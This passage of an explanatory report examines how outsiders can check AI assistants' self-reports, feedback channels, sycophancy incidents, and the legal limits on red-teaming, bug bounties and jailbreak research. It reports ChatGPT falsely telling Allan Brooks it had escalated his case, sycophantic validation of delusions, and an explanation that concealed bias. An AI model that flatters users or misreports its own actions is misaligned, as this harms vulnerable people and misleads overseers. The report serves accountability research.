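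Several groups ran versions of the experiment in 2026. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested two models with published weights, Qwen and Llama, on 821 concepts. Both detected many of the planted concepts and raised no false alarms in control runs, but they often named the wrong concept. Qwen guessed "apple" in 74.8% of its wrong answers. So a model may detect that something is off and then guess what it is.

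Singh and colleagues questioned whether the models detect interference or just anything odd. They added trials in which nobody touched the activations and the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, often labelled these trials as planted thoughts. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models still couldn't tell the cases apart. The researchers conclude that passing Lindsey's test doesn't prove that models can introspect, but they don't conclude that models can't. The findings may not carry over to Claude, because nobody outside Anthropic could run the experiment on the model Lindsey used.

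Other results are more favourable to models' self-reports. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the detection effect in an open Qwen model and examined the probabilities behind its replies for weaker signals that the written answers might not show. It is not yet known whether those signals would survive the test that Singh and colleagues designed. Anthropic reported in 2026 that a small set of Claude's internal patterns, unlike the rest of its processing, plays a role like that of the brain activity people can describe and control. If so, Claude might give well-grounded answers to some questions about its processing, but it would be unable to report on most of it.

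### Explanations that predict behaviour

An explanation can be useful without fully describing the model's computation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) make the best case for models' explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, where they ask whether the explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next.

They took 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and gave them yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease. Each model answered and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first one's decision on a similar case, with one or two details changed, once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

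(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it closes 9 of the 30 points between 70% and 100%, a score of 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations also scored higher than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. That is evidence that the explanations contain something an outside observer couldn't supply.

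But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it swerved and killed the men. A reader who trusted the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue. This looks like a concealed bias, but the case wasn't typical. In the income task, for instance, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the person's education changed, and no more common when sex, race or age did.

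The study covers short decisions that the model had just made from a structured profile, so it offers no support for a model's account of how the company trained it or why its behaviour changed last month.

### Checking a self-report

Suppose an assistant accepts a false claim about vaccines and then explains that it did so because the user had mentioned being a nurse. A tester can treat this explanation as a hypothesis and run the same opening in 200 fresh chats that mention the user is a nurse and 200 that don't, which is enough to tell a 10% rate of agreement from a 20% one. If the rates match, the explanation was probably wrong. If they differ, the detail matters, and the tester can replace "nurse" with "engineer" to see whether any profession has the same effect. The tester can also ask someone who hasn't seen the assistant's explanation to propose causes, since the explanation is only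 useful if it is more accurate than an ordinary guess.

The nurse hypothesis is easy to check because it concerns the effect of an input. Other claims need different evidence:

| What the assistant claims | What could confirm it |
|---|---|
| A detail in the conversation changed its answer | Repeated fresh chats with that detail removed or replaced |
| It used a particular method to reach the answer | White-box tests that alter the internal computation and watch the result |
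| The service can't do something, such as restore data | The documentation, or an attempt to do it |
| Its instructions changed last week | The company's change log, or saved copies of the system prompt |

Outsiders can't yet count on developers to have checked whether a chatbot's account of its reasoning is accurate. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company conceded that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that Anthropic and OpenAI now report some tests of whether the chain of thought reflects the model's actual reasoning, though they test and report it differently. No leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of these tests.

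A reporter whose only source is a chat with the assistant can still ask the company whether the assistant's claim is true. The Hill asked X for comment on Grok's suspension, and the press team did not immediately respond.

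## What happens to feedback sent through the product

People who see an assistant endorse a false belief can reply in the chat, press the thumbs-down button, fill in a report form or write to customer support. All four routes send something to the company, but they differ in who looks at it, how long the company keeps it and whether anybody replies.

### Four routes for one complaint

Suppose an assistant tells someone that vaccines contain tracking chips, and the person types back that this is false and that the developers should know. The model replies, often with an apology. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the exchange stays in the user's ChatGPT account until the user deletes it, after which OpenAI schedules it for erasure within 30 days, with some exceptions. OpenAI may train on it unless the user has opted out. Automated tools scan prompts and replies, but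 OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes them as looking for harmful content and breaches of its usage policies. They typically respond by warning the user or blocking the reply. A polite message saying that the assistant got a fact wrong would probably not trigger them.

Complaining to the model does not notify the company. The complaint is stored on the company's servers among billions of other messages, and no employee has a particular reason to read it.

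OpenAI may train on the entire conversation attached to a thumbs-down, even if the user has opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic also stores the whole conversation when a Claude user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Its *How long do you store my data?* says it keeps feedback for five years, compared with ten years in a July 2024 copy of its policy. For business customers, according to *Is my data used for training?*, Anthropic removes the link to the user's and customer's identifiers before using the feedback. This protects the sender but makes a personal reply unlikely. Anthropic's consumer terms, as reproduced by the monitoring site ConductAtlas, allow the company to use feedback however it chooses "without any obligation" to the person who sent it.

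OpenAI's report form covers content that may break its terms of use or the law. Automated systems and trained staff review these reports. OpenAI may also pass reported content to its Model Quality team, which can add filters so that ChatGPT stops relying on unreliable sources. That would help if the vaccine claim came from an unreliable website. If the model produced the claim unaided, the user has to explain which rule a wrong answer breaks. OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* explains that people without an account, such as a worried relative, can report a chat that someone has shared by link. MLex's *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, tested ChatGPT's reporting system in 2025 and judged it below baseline expectations.

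Of the four routes, writing to support is the most likely to get a human reply. OpenAI may also use support conversations for training if the user has left the training setting on. A reply doesn't mean the complaint has reached anyone who can change the model, as Allan Brooks found in 2025.

### Allan Brooks and the false escalation

In May 2025, Brooks, an entrepreneur in Ontario with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT to explain pi. Over about three weeks the conversation grew to more than a million words. ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), his lawyers count more than 50 times he asked for a reality check and allege that ChatGPT reassured him in each case. He began to doubt the discovery after describing it to Google's Gemini,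 which put the chance of it being true at close to zero.

Brooks then asked ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. It replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. When he asked for proof, it wrote that it had submitted several critical flags and that staff would review the session by hand as a high-severity incident.

None of this had happened. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the transcripts with Brooks's permission and published an analysis that October. Nolan (2025) reported in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew that ChatGPT had lacked this ability. ChatGPT's replies were so insistent that he asked the company whether it had added it, and OpenAI confirmed that it hadn't. According to Futurism, Adler also pointed out that ChatGPT can't tell whether OpenAI's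 automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team. Adler found the replies largely generic or misdirected. They included advice on personalisation settings, and support did not pass the case to the company's Trust & Safety team. Brooks's lawyers write that after he sent several emails to get past automated responses, a support agent acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". Both accounts can be accurate, because an agent can recognise a serious problem without escalating it. Asked about Adler's findings, OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the product responds to people in distress. The statement Nolan quoted doesn't mention the support replies.

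Adler also tested whether software could have caught the problem without a complaint. He ran OpenAI's own safety classifiers, programs that label text, on more than 200 ChatGPT messages from one conversation. They flagged 83% of the messages for over-validating Brooks, 86% for unwavering agreement and 91% for affirming that he was unique. The rates varied between conversations, and automated labels contain errors. But a detector doesn't need to be very accurate to pick out a conversation where it flags four in five messages. Adler concluded that OpenAI had a usable signal but hadn't set up anything to act on it.

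### When the company has the words

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces part of a complaint by a woman whose former boyfriend was stalking her. She alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account in August 2025 over suspected weapons activity, and that a human reviewer restored it the next day. In November she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse. She says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling", promised appropriate action and never followed up. If the allegations are true, OpenAI had both an automatic warning and a report from the person at risk, and neither led to a lasting restriction on the account.

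Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI in July 2026 over ChatGPT conversations that he claims worsened a manic episode. He argues in his complaint that OpenAI knew about his condition because he had repeatedly told ChatGPT about it, according to The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions*. The practical advice above is based on the opposite view. A court may decide that a company that stores a user's words and has software that can read them should be held responsible for what they contain. Until courts settle that, someone who wants a person at the company to know about a problem needs to contact one directly.

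### How ratings helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic

Feedback from the thumb buttons affects the model through training, but nobody reads it as a complaint. In April 2025 it contributed to the behaviour that Brooks's lawyers later complained about.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of how it used ChatGPT users' ratings in training. After a model's initial training, OpenAI refines it by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, among other things. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets. For an update to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

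A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose one reply corrects a user's false belief and scores 8 for quality and 4 for approval, while another agrees with the user and scores 5 for quality and 9 for approval. If approval has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the correcting reply leads by 3 − 8w. Once approval makes up more than three-eighths of the total weight, training favours the reply that agrees, even though the measure of quality is unchanged.

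OpenAI believed that something similar had happened. Its early assessment was that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' thumb ratings had probably amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The thumb ratings are therefore a likely contributor, but not the proven cause.

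Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and ratings and usage figures from a trial with a small share of users also looked good. Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update despite the testers' concerns because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

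The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users who noticed a difference had little to check their impressions against.

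OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Simon Willison criticised it as thin. A longer account followed on 2 May, and he compared it to a good report on a service outage (Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). It covers things outsiders could not have learned from any number of chats, including what the testers noticed and why managers overruled them. But OpenAI chose what to disclose, and outsiders had no independent way to check it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that OpenAI released the update despite recognised issues. OpenAI admits only to earlier discussions of sycophancy and vague unease among testers, not to a specific warning.

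Earlier feedback had pointed to a wider problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of emails in March, before the update. The senders were delighted with ChatGPT, believing that it understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Brooks's conversations began in May, after the rollback, so restoring the older version hadn't removed the problem.

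### Reports that came before the diagnosis

Users noticed the April update within days, partly because it changed the product for everybody in the same direction. Complaints are much harder to interpret when a fault affects only some requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes such a case, in which three separate infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's replies during August and early September. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A third disrupted how the system picked the next word.

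The bugs overlapped, and each affected different models and hardware at different rates, so no single cause was apparent from the reports. Some users had problems while others noticed nothing wrong. Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic made the routing fault much worse. Complaints jumped that day, but the company didn't immediately connect them to the change.

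Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. The best practical argument for pressing the thumbs-down button after a bad answer is that it gives engineers an example they may examine, whereas they learn only that somebody is unhappy from a social media post. The routing fault began in early August and Anthropic published its explanation in mid-September, so even a company that wanted the reports took weeks to make sense of them.

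### Who rates, and what a rating measures

People choose whether to rate a reply, and someone who holds a false belief is badly placed to judge whether the assistant should have confirmed it. For example, an assistant might correct 900 of 1,000 such users and agree with the other 100. If one in ten of each group rates the reply, and people like agreement and dislike correction, the company receives 90 thumbs-down for accurate replies and 10 thumbs-up for inaccurate ones, so all 100 ratings count in favour of confirming false beliefs.

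Real users vary more than that, and some thank an assistant for correcting them. But participants in a study that Brooks's lawyers cite rated sycophantic replies as higher quality and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again. Brooks bought a subscription within a week of starting on his mathematical theories and spent more than 300 hours with ChatGPT in 21 days. By the usage measures a company might watch during a product trial, he would have looked like a satisfied customer until he stopped believing ChatGPT.

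Outsiders can't correct for this, because they don't see the ratings. OpenAI's account of the April update omits how many users complained and what share of ratings were negative. Public counts of harm are a poor substitute for the company's data. Nolan reported in October 2025 that researchers had found at least 17 cases of people falling into delusional spirals after long chatbot conversations. That same month, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of mania or psychosis, which Brooks's lawyers convert to 560,000 people. The two figures measure different things, since a chatbot may not have caused the signs OpenAI counted, but only OpenAI had the data to produce the larger one.

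A user who sends a rating also has no power to demand an answer, which Bovens's definition of accountability requires. Formal flaw reports and legal complaints can put more pressure on a company to respond, but a user who presses thumbs-down normally doesn't learn what happened next.

### Whether user pressure works

GPT-4o's history after the rollback suggests that users can sometimes change a company's mind. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested publicly, and OpenAI soon brought the model back for paying subscribers, a reversal that *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* recounts. Altman wrote on X that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake.

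This was easier than getting an answer to a complaint like Brooks's because everyone could see what had changed, the protesters all wanted the same thing, and some of them were paying customers who could cancel. And OpenAI could satisfy them by switching an existing model back on, without having to find a fault, open its records or admit what it had known.

The protest also shows that user pressure doesn't reliably favour accuracy. In April users had complained that GPT-4o flattered them too much, and in August others demanded its return because they missed its warmth. Several plaintiffs now blame the restored model for reinforcing their delusions. Altman addressed both sides in his post, adding that OpenAI didn't want its AI to reinforce the beliefs of fragile users prone to delusion.

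The reprieve lasted about six months. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o, partly because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Some of them protested again, but OpenAI retired the model in February.

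## Testing without the company's permission

An outsider whose feedback has no effect can still gather better evidence. A researcher can buy a subscription or an API key like any other customer, write a set of prompts about false beliefs, save the replies and publish the results. The company doesn't choose the questions and can't edit the findings. But customers must accept the company's terms to sign up, and these prohibit some of the most informative tests.

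### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individuals using ChatGPT outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, forbid users to extract output automatically or bypass the service's safety measures. A reporter can type 200 prompts into ChatGPT by hand but may not use a script to do it. OpenAI's agreement with business customers, who include API users, allows them to extract data in the ways the service permits, so a program can collect replies through the API. This pushes large studies towards the API, although the same model name can give quite different results in ChatGPT.

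Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to both its apps and its API. Users may not intentionally bypass the product's restrictions without Anthropic's prior authorisation. This includes jailbreaking, which means getting a model to give answers its developer has tried to make it refuse. The policy also prohibits creating misleading health information.

Asking Claude whether vaccines contain tracking chips breaks none of these rules. It's less clear how they apply when a test succeeds. Suppose Claude offered to draft a whistleblower memo about tampered vials, as ChatGPT-4o once did, and a researcher accepted to see how far the model would go. The researcher would be producing the kind of text Anthropic prohibits, and would have to guess whether the company would treat this as research.

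Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five had rules against abusing the platform, which often covered breaching its guardrails. Other rules affected researchers who use a model as a research tool. Anthropic prohibited most systems that infer people's emotions, although inferring emotions is a common method in social science. OpenAI required its own review and approval for national security work, but Davidson and colleagues found no link for requesting it. Google's rules were spread over several documents, so it was hard to tell which applied. The study analysed documents and didn't include interviews with researchers, so it can't show how much research these rules have stopped.

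### Suspensions and legal risk

Losing an account is the most immediate risk. Anthropic may warn, slow down, suspend or cut off users it suspects of a violation. OpenAI may suspend anyone it finds has broken its terms, or whose use could cause risk or harm to the company or others. Users can appeal through OpenAI's support team, which also handled Allan Brooks's case and sent him advice on personalisation settings.

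*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper leaves out most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers can't check these cases. The one case it describes is that of the artist Reid Southen, who found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Continuing the work cost hundreds of dollars because the company didn't refund subscriptions and blocked credit cards and e-mail addresses. Southen co-wrote the paper, so this is a first-hand account but also one side of a dispute.

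Midjourney's terms at the time warned users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Most companies' terms are less threatening, but researchers still worry about two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) allows them when someone circumvents a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted work. How far the first law covers adversarial prompts is a complicated legal question. In its defence against the New York Times, OpenAI has argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but companies can still sue.

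The contract also creates some risk. An organisation that uses OpenAI's services for individuals agrees, as far as the law allows, to cover the company's losses if a third party sues over that use. A university might therefore have reason to ask how its staff use the services. OpenAI limits its own liability to $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater.

These risks affect research even when nobody gets suspended. Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers chose milder tests, such as text instead of images, and shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. Many waited to see what happened to whoever went first. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had gone ahead with safety research, and they acknowledge that it leaves out people the risks deterred. The real effect is probably larger, though nobody has measured it.

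### The safe harbor proposal

A safe harbor is a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test a system in good faith under stated rules. Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two such promises voluntarily.

Under the legal promise, the company wouldn't sue over research into any flaw, including output that its usage policy prohibits. Protection would depend on what researchers did, not on who they are. They would have to tell the company about a flaw before publishing, wait for an agreed period, protect other people's privacy, take extra care with the most dangerous findings and obey the law. In a dispute, they would have to be able to justify their conduct in court. The company couldn't be the only judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic both reserved at the time. No company can promise immunity from criminal law, which matters most for image generators because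 producing some images is illegal whatever the purpose.

The technical promise is that the company won't close researchers' accounts for such work. A company can't easily tell a researcher's harmful prompt from a criminal's, so the paper proposes two ways to identify researchers. In the first, universities and non-profits vet researchers, issue them API keys and are answerable for any misuse of those keys. In the second, researchers register their plans beforehand, including the sensitive topics, the dates and the API key. If the company's systems flag the account, staff compare its activity with the registered plan. If the company suspends a researcher anyway, the researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who decides within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

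Registration would suit a university laboratory better than it would suit Southen. In the paper's sketch, the company checks that the account belongs to a recognised academic or research institution, so a freelance artist or reporter might not qualify. The company would also know which account is running the test. This wouldn't matter for most research, but someone investigating whether a company treats testers differently from customers would have to stay unregistered.

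The paper also set out what seven companies offered in early 2024:

| Company | Legal safe harbor | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives reasons for enforcement | Appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partial | Yes | No | Partial |
| Anthropic | Partial | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | No | Partial | No |
| Meta | Partial | No | No | No |
| Cohere | Partial | No | No | No |
| Inflection | No | No | Partial | Partial |
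| Midjourney | No | No | No | Partial |

Most of the partial safe harbors covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. OpenAI's also covered "academic model safety research", which the company added in response to a draft of the paper, though the paper still found the scope ambiguous. Cohere allowed deliberate stress testing if the tester reported any harmful output immediately.

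More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The signers asked for the legal safe harbor and for independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications, so that companies wouldn't pick their own evaluators (quoted in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations*, 2024). Leading AI companies had promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, the Federation judged that few had done so.

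### The copyright exemption

Unlike the safe harbor, a change in the law would not depend on each company's agreement, and one attempt at such a change was already under way. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions from Section 1201. An existing exemption covers research that looks for security flaws. In June 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new one covering research into bias in generative AI. The final rule describes the requested exemption as covering research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output.

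NTIA, which the Copyright Office must consult, supported enabling this research. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, recommended against the exemption because she found that the harms the researchers described came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from Section 1201. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported that she accepted that the trustworthiness of AI matters but thought that legislators or another agency might be better placed to deal with it. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted her recommendations in full that October, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an official, Suzy Wilson, telling reporters that the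 refusal was not a judgement on the research itself.

Perlmutter's reasoning fits what happened to Southen. An exemption would have protected him from one kind of lawsuit, but Midjourney could still have closed his account. The law also remains as uncertain as before, because the Office didn't decide whether jailbreaking a chatbot violates Section 1201. The next round is due in 2027.

### What companies have adopted since

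Companies can now adopt the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a template from HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for other companies. A company that uses it agrees to exempt good-faith AI research from conflicting parts of its terms, and not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections. This contract gives researchers much of the protection that the copyright exemption would have given them by law, but only against that company. Researchers must also report their work to the company while the programme is running. The template doesn't mention account suspensions, though a company that has waived those terms would have lost its usual grounds for suspending a researcher.

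A template protects researchers only once a company adopts it. In May 2026 Anthropic stopped taking reports through its old vulnerability programme and moved them to a new one. HackerOne's record of the old programme, as Anthropic (2026) left it, lists a safe harbor for security research as in force but leaves the field for AI research blank. The new programme may have different terms.

The general terms have changed less. OpenAI's 2026 terms for individuals contain no exception for research, so a researcher has to look for protection in a separate policy or programme. Anthropic requires prior authorisation, so it can learn of a test before it happens and refuse it. In 2026, Davidson and colleagues were still asking for a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, under ethical oversight. They suggested modelling it on the licences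 that universities already sign for commercial software and datasets.

### Bug bounties and their confidentiality terms

In practice, companies have mostly given permission through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding specified kinds of flaw. The main AI safety bounties differ in who can take part and what they may say afterwards:

| Programme | Who can take part | What it pays for | What participants may publish |
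|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks that reveal harmful biological information, up to $35,000 | That the programme exists and that they took part |
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge, $50,000 | Subject to a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, safety | Public programme | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Not covered in the announcement |

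Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives participants free access to a model with its current protections so they can look for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of questions. Participants need the company's consent to publish any information about the models they tested or any jailbreak they found, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may store and publish the data they submit indefinitely.

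Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a working method for extracting biological weapons information could help someone use it. But the rules also cover much less dangerous facts. A participant who found ten universal jailbreaks in a month couldn't say so publicly without permission, so readers would have only the company's account of how well its protections had worked.

In July, OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty a standing private programme and doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. The public safety bounty, which OpenAI (2026) launched in March, excludes ordinary jailbreaks. An attack that uses outside text to trick an agent into harming its user qualifies only if it works at least half the time. An attack that works one time in ten would not qualify, but someone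 who tried it on ten users would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

The assistant that confirms false beliefs doesn't fit any of the three. It involves no jailbreak, because the user states a belief and the assistant agrees. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy, but a general tendency to agree with people has no single fault to fix. The company that receives a flaw report also decides which flaws qualify.

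### Flaw reports

Software security has a public system for reporting faults, known as CVE, which gives each vulnerability a number so that users can look it up. OpenAI assigns these numbers to security flaws in its products, but its policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with what a model writes. The company asks people to report those through separate channels.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which Longpre also led, proposes a similar system for AI. The first part is a standard report, so that a developer can reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency without a long correspondence. The report lists the system and version, when the flaw appeared, how to reproduce it, which policy it violates, who could be harmed and how severely. For the false-beliefs case, a researcher might report that ChatGPT on the free plan endorsed the user's mistake in 40 of 200 chats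 in October, up from 20 of 200 in September, and attach all 400 chats.

The second part is for developers to run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and come with a legal safe harbor. The third is a body that would pass each report on to everyone affected, much as coordinating centres do for software. This matters because flaws often carry over from one company's model to another's, and many products may run on a single model. Without such a body, a researcher who finds the same failure in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini has to report it to three companies separately. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that the likelihood of a reply varied widely from company to company.

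A shared system would also need a common severity scale. Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model in 2026, noting that no agreed framework existed. It also opened a HackerOne channel for suspected jailbreaks involving cyberattacks. A common scale would help developers and governments compare reports, but it wouldn't oblige developers to respond to them.

### Who gets permission

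Researchers who can't afford large tests can apply for free API credits. OpenAI had a researcher access programme in early 2024 and subsidised some of the work, while Anthropic had a more limited early access scheme. Anthropic's help pages still listed an External Researcher Access Program in 2026. Anthropic's usage policy applies to everyone who submits prompts, so a researcher with free credits still needs the company's prior authorisation to attempt a jailbreak.

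Critics object that the companies choose whom to help. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into its programmes, and that applicants without connections might never hear back. Some of this may be because small teams have long queues. But a company has an interest in preferring researchers who share its outlook, and applicants who get no reply can't tell whether that happened. Longpre and colleagues' wider calls for independent oversight respond to the same problem.

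Researchers can test a model without the company's permission by downloading its published weights and running it on their own computers. Much of the early work used Meta's Llama for this reason. In its 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute listed published weights for older or less capable models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and none from Anthropic. A sycophancy result for one of those models doesn't show how the company's current assistant treats its users.

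The argument for restricting permission is that it limits misuse. If a company let anyone claim to be a researcher, someone seeking help with a cyberattack could do so too. Longpre and colleagues reply that their safe harbor protects only people who follow the disclosure rules, and that companies could still act against everyone else. This would let companies punish misuse, but it does less to prevent it. If a model has given someone working instructions for an attack, that person still has them even if the company later finds they acted in bad faith. Longpre and colleagues concede that the trade-off needs more empirical study.

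Anthropic has responded by vetting users. Its products block some cybersecurity and biology requests as they arrive, but users can now apply for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic may also write different restrictions into contracts with some government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. These schemes allow legitimate security work that a blanket block would prevent, but Anthropic sets the eligibility criteria and can turn applicants down.

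The misuse argument against testing without permission is strongest for biology and cyberattacks, where a single successful answer could help someone do serious damage. It is much weaker for research on whether chatbots agree with false beliefs, since a transcript of a chatbot endorsing a vaccine myth gives an attacker nothing new. A company could allow this research in its general terms of service, including automated collection of responses from the chat page at a limited rate, without loosening its safeguards on weapons.

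## Chat logs, leaks and court files

Test prompts can't show how many people bring false beliefs to a chatbot, how long they keep talking or what they do afterwards. Answering those questions requires records of real use, and AI companies hold nearly all of them. Outsiders see a small share through volunteers, the companies' own studies, reporters and lawsuits.

### Chats exchanged for free access

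The largest public collection is WildChat. To build it, Zhao and colleagues, in *WildChat* (2024), put two chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Anyone could use them for free if they let the researchers collect and publish the conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that users had to consent twice. The first release covers 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024 and holds 1,039,785 conversations, by the count in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026).

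WildChat contains real people's conversations with two chatbots that called OpenAI's API, so users got the company's models without ChatGPT's memory or system prompt. They probably weren't typical ChatGPT users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that a free service with no login might attract people on low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people trying to get forbidden content. *Trust No Bot* (2024) makes a similar point about sensitive requests.

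*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations in WildChat-4.8M, an expanded edition of the dataset, and much of this activity didn't look like conversation. The study dropped everything from September 2024 onwards. Someone who used the full set to track false beliefs month by month could mistake a burst of automated traffic for a change in the assistant.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) is another collection of a million conversations, gathered between April and August 2023 from a demonstration site for the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models' replies and vote for the better one. Visitors accepted terms that allowed the release of their chats. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) analysed the 777,453 English conversations and described them as evaluation sessions, in which people probe the models and often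 start with hostile or explicit prompts.

Those English conversations average fewer than two user messages each, with 1,498,473 in total, and WildChat conversations average between two and three. Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT ran to more than a million words, so neither collection is likely to contain much like it.

Publishing chat logs lets anyone check an analysis, but it also exposes the users. Zhao and colleagues removed personal details automatically and replaced IP addresses with scrambled codes. They acknowledged that researchers could still use those codes and the browser information to link one person's conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* reports that later studies found sensitive details the automatic removal had missed. People who agreed to publication in 2023 can't take back copies that others have downloaded.

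### Histories that users donate

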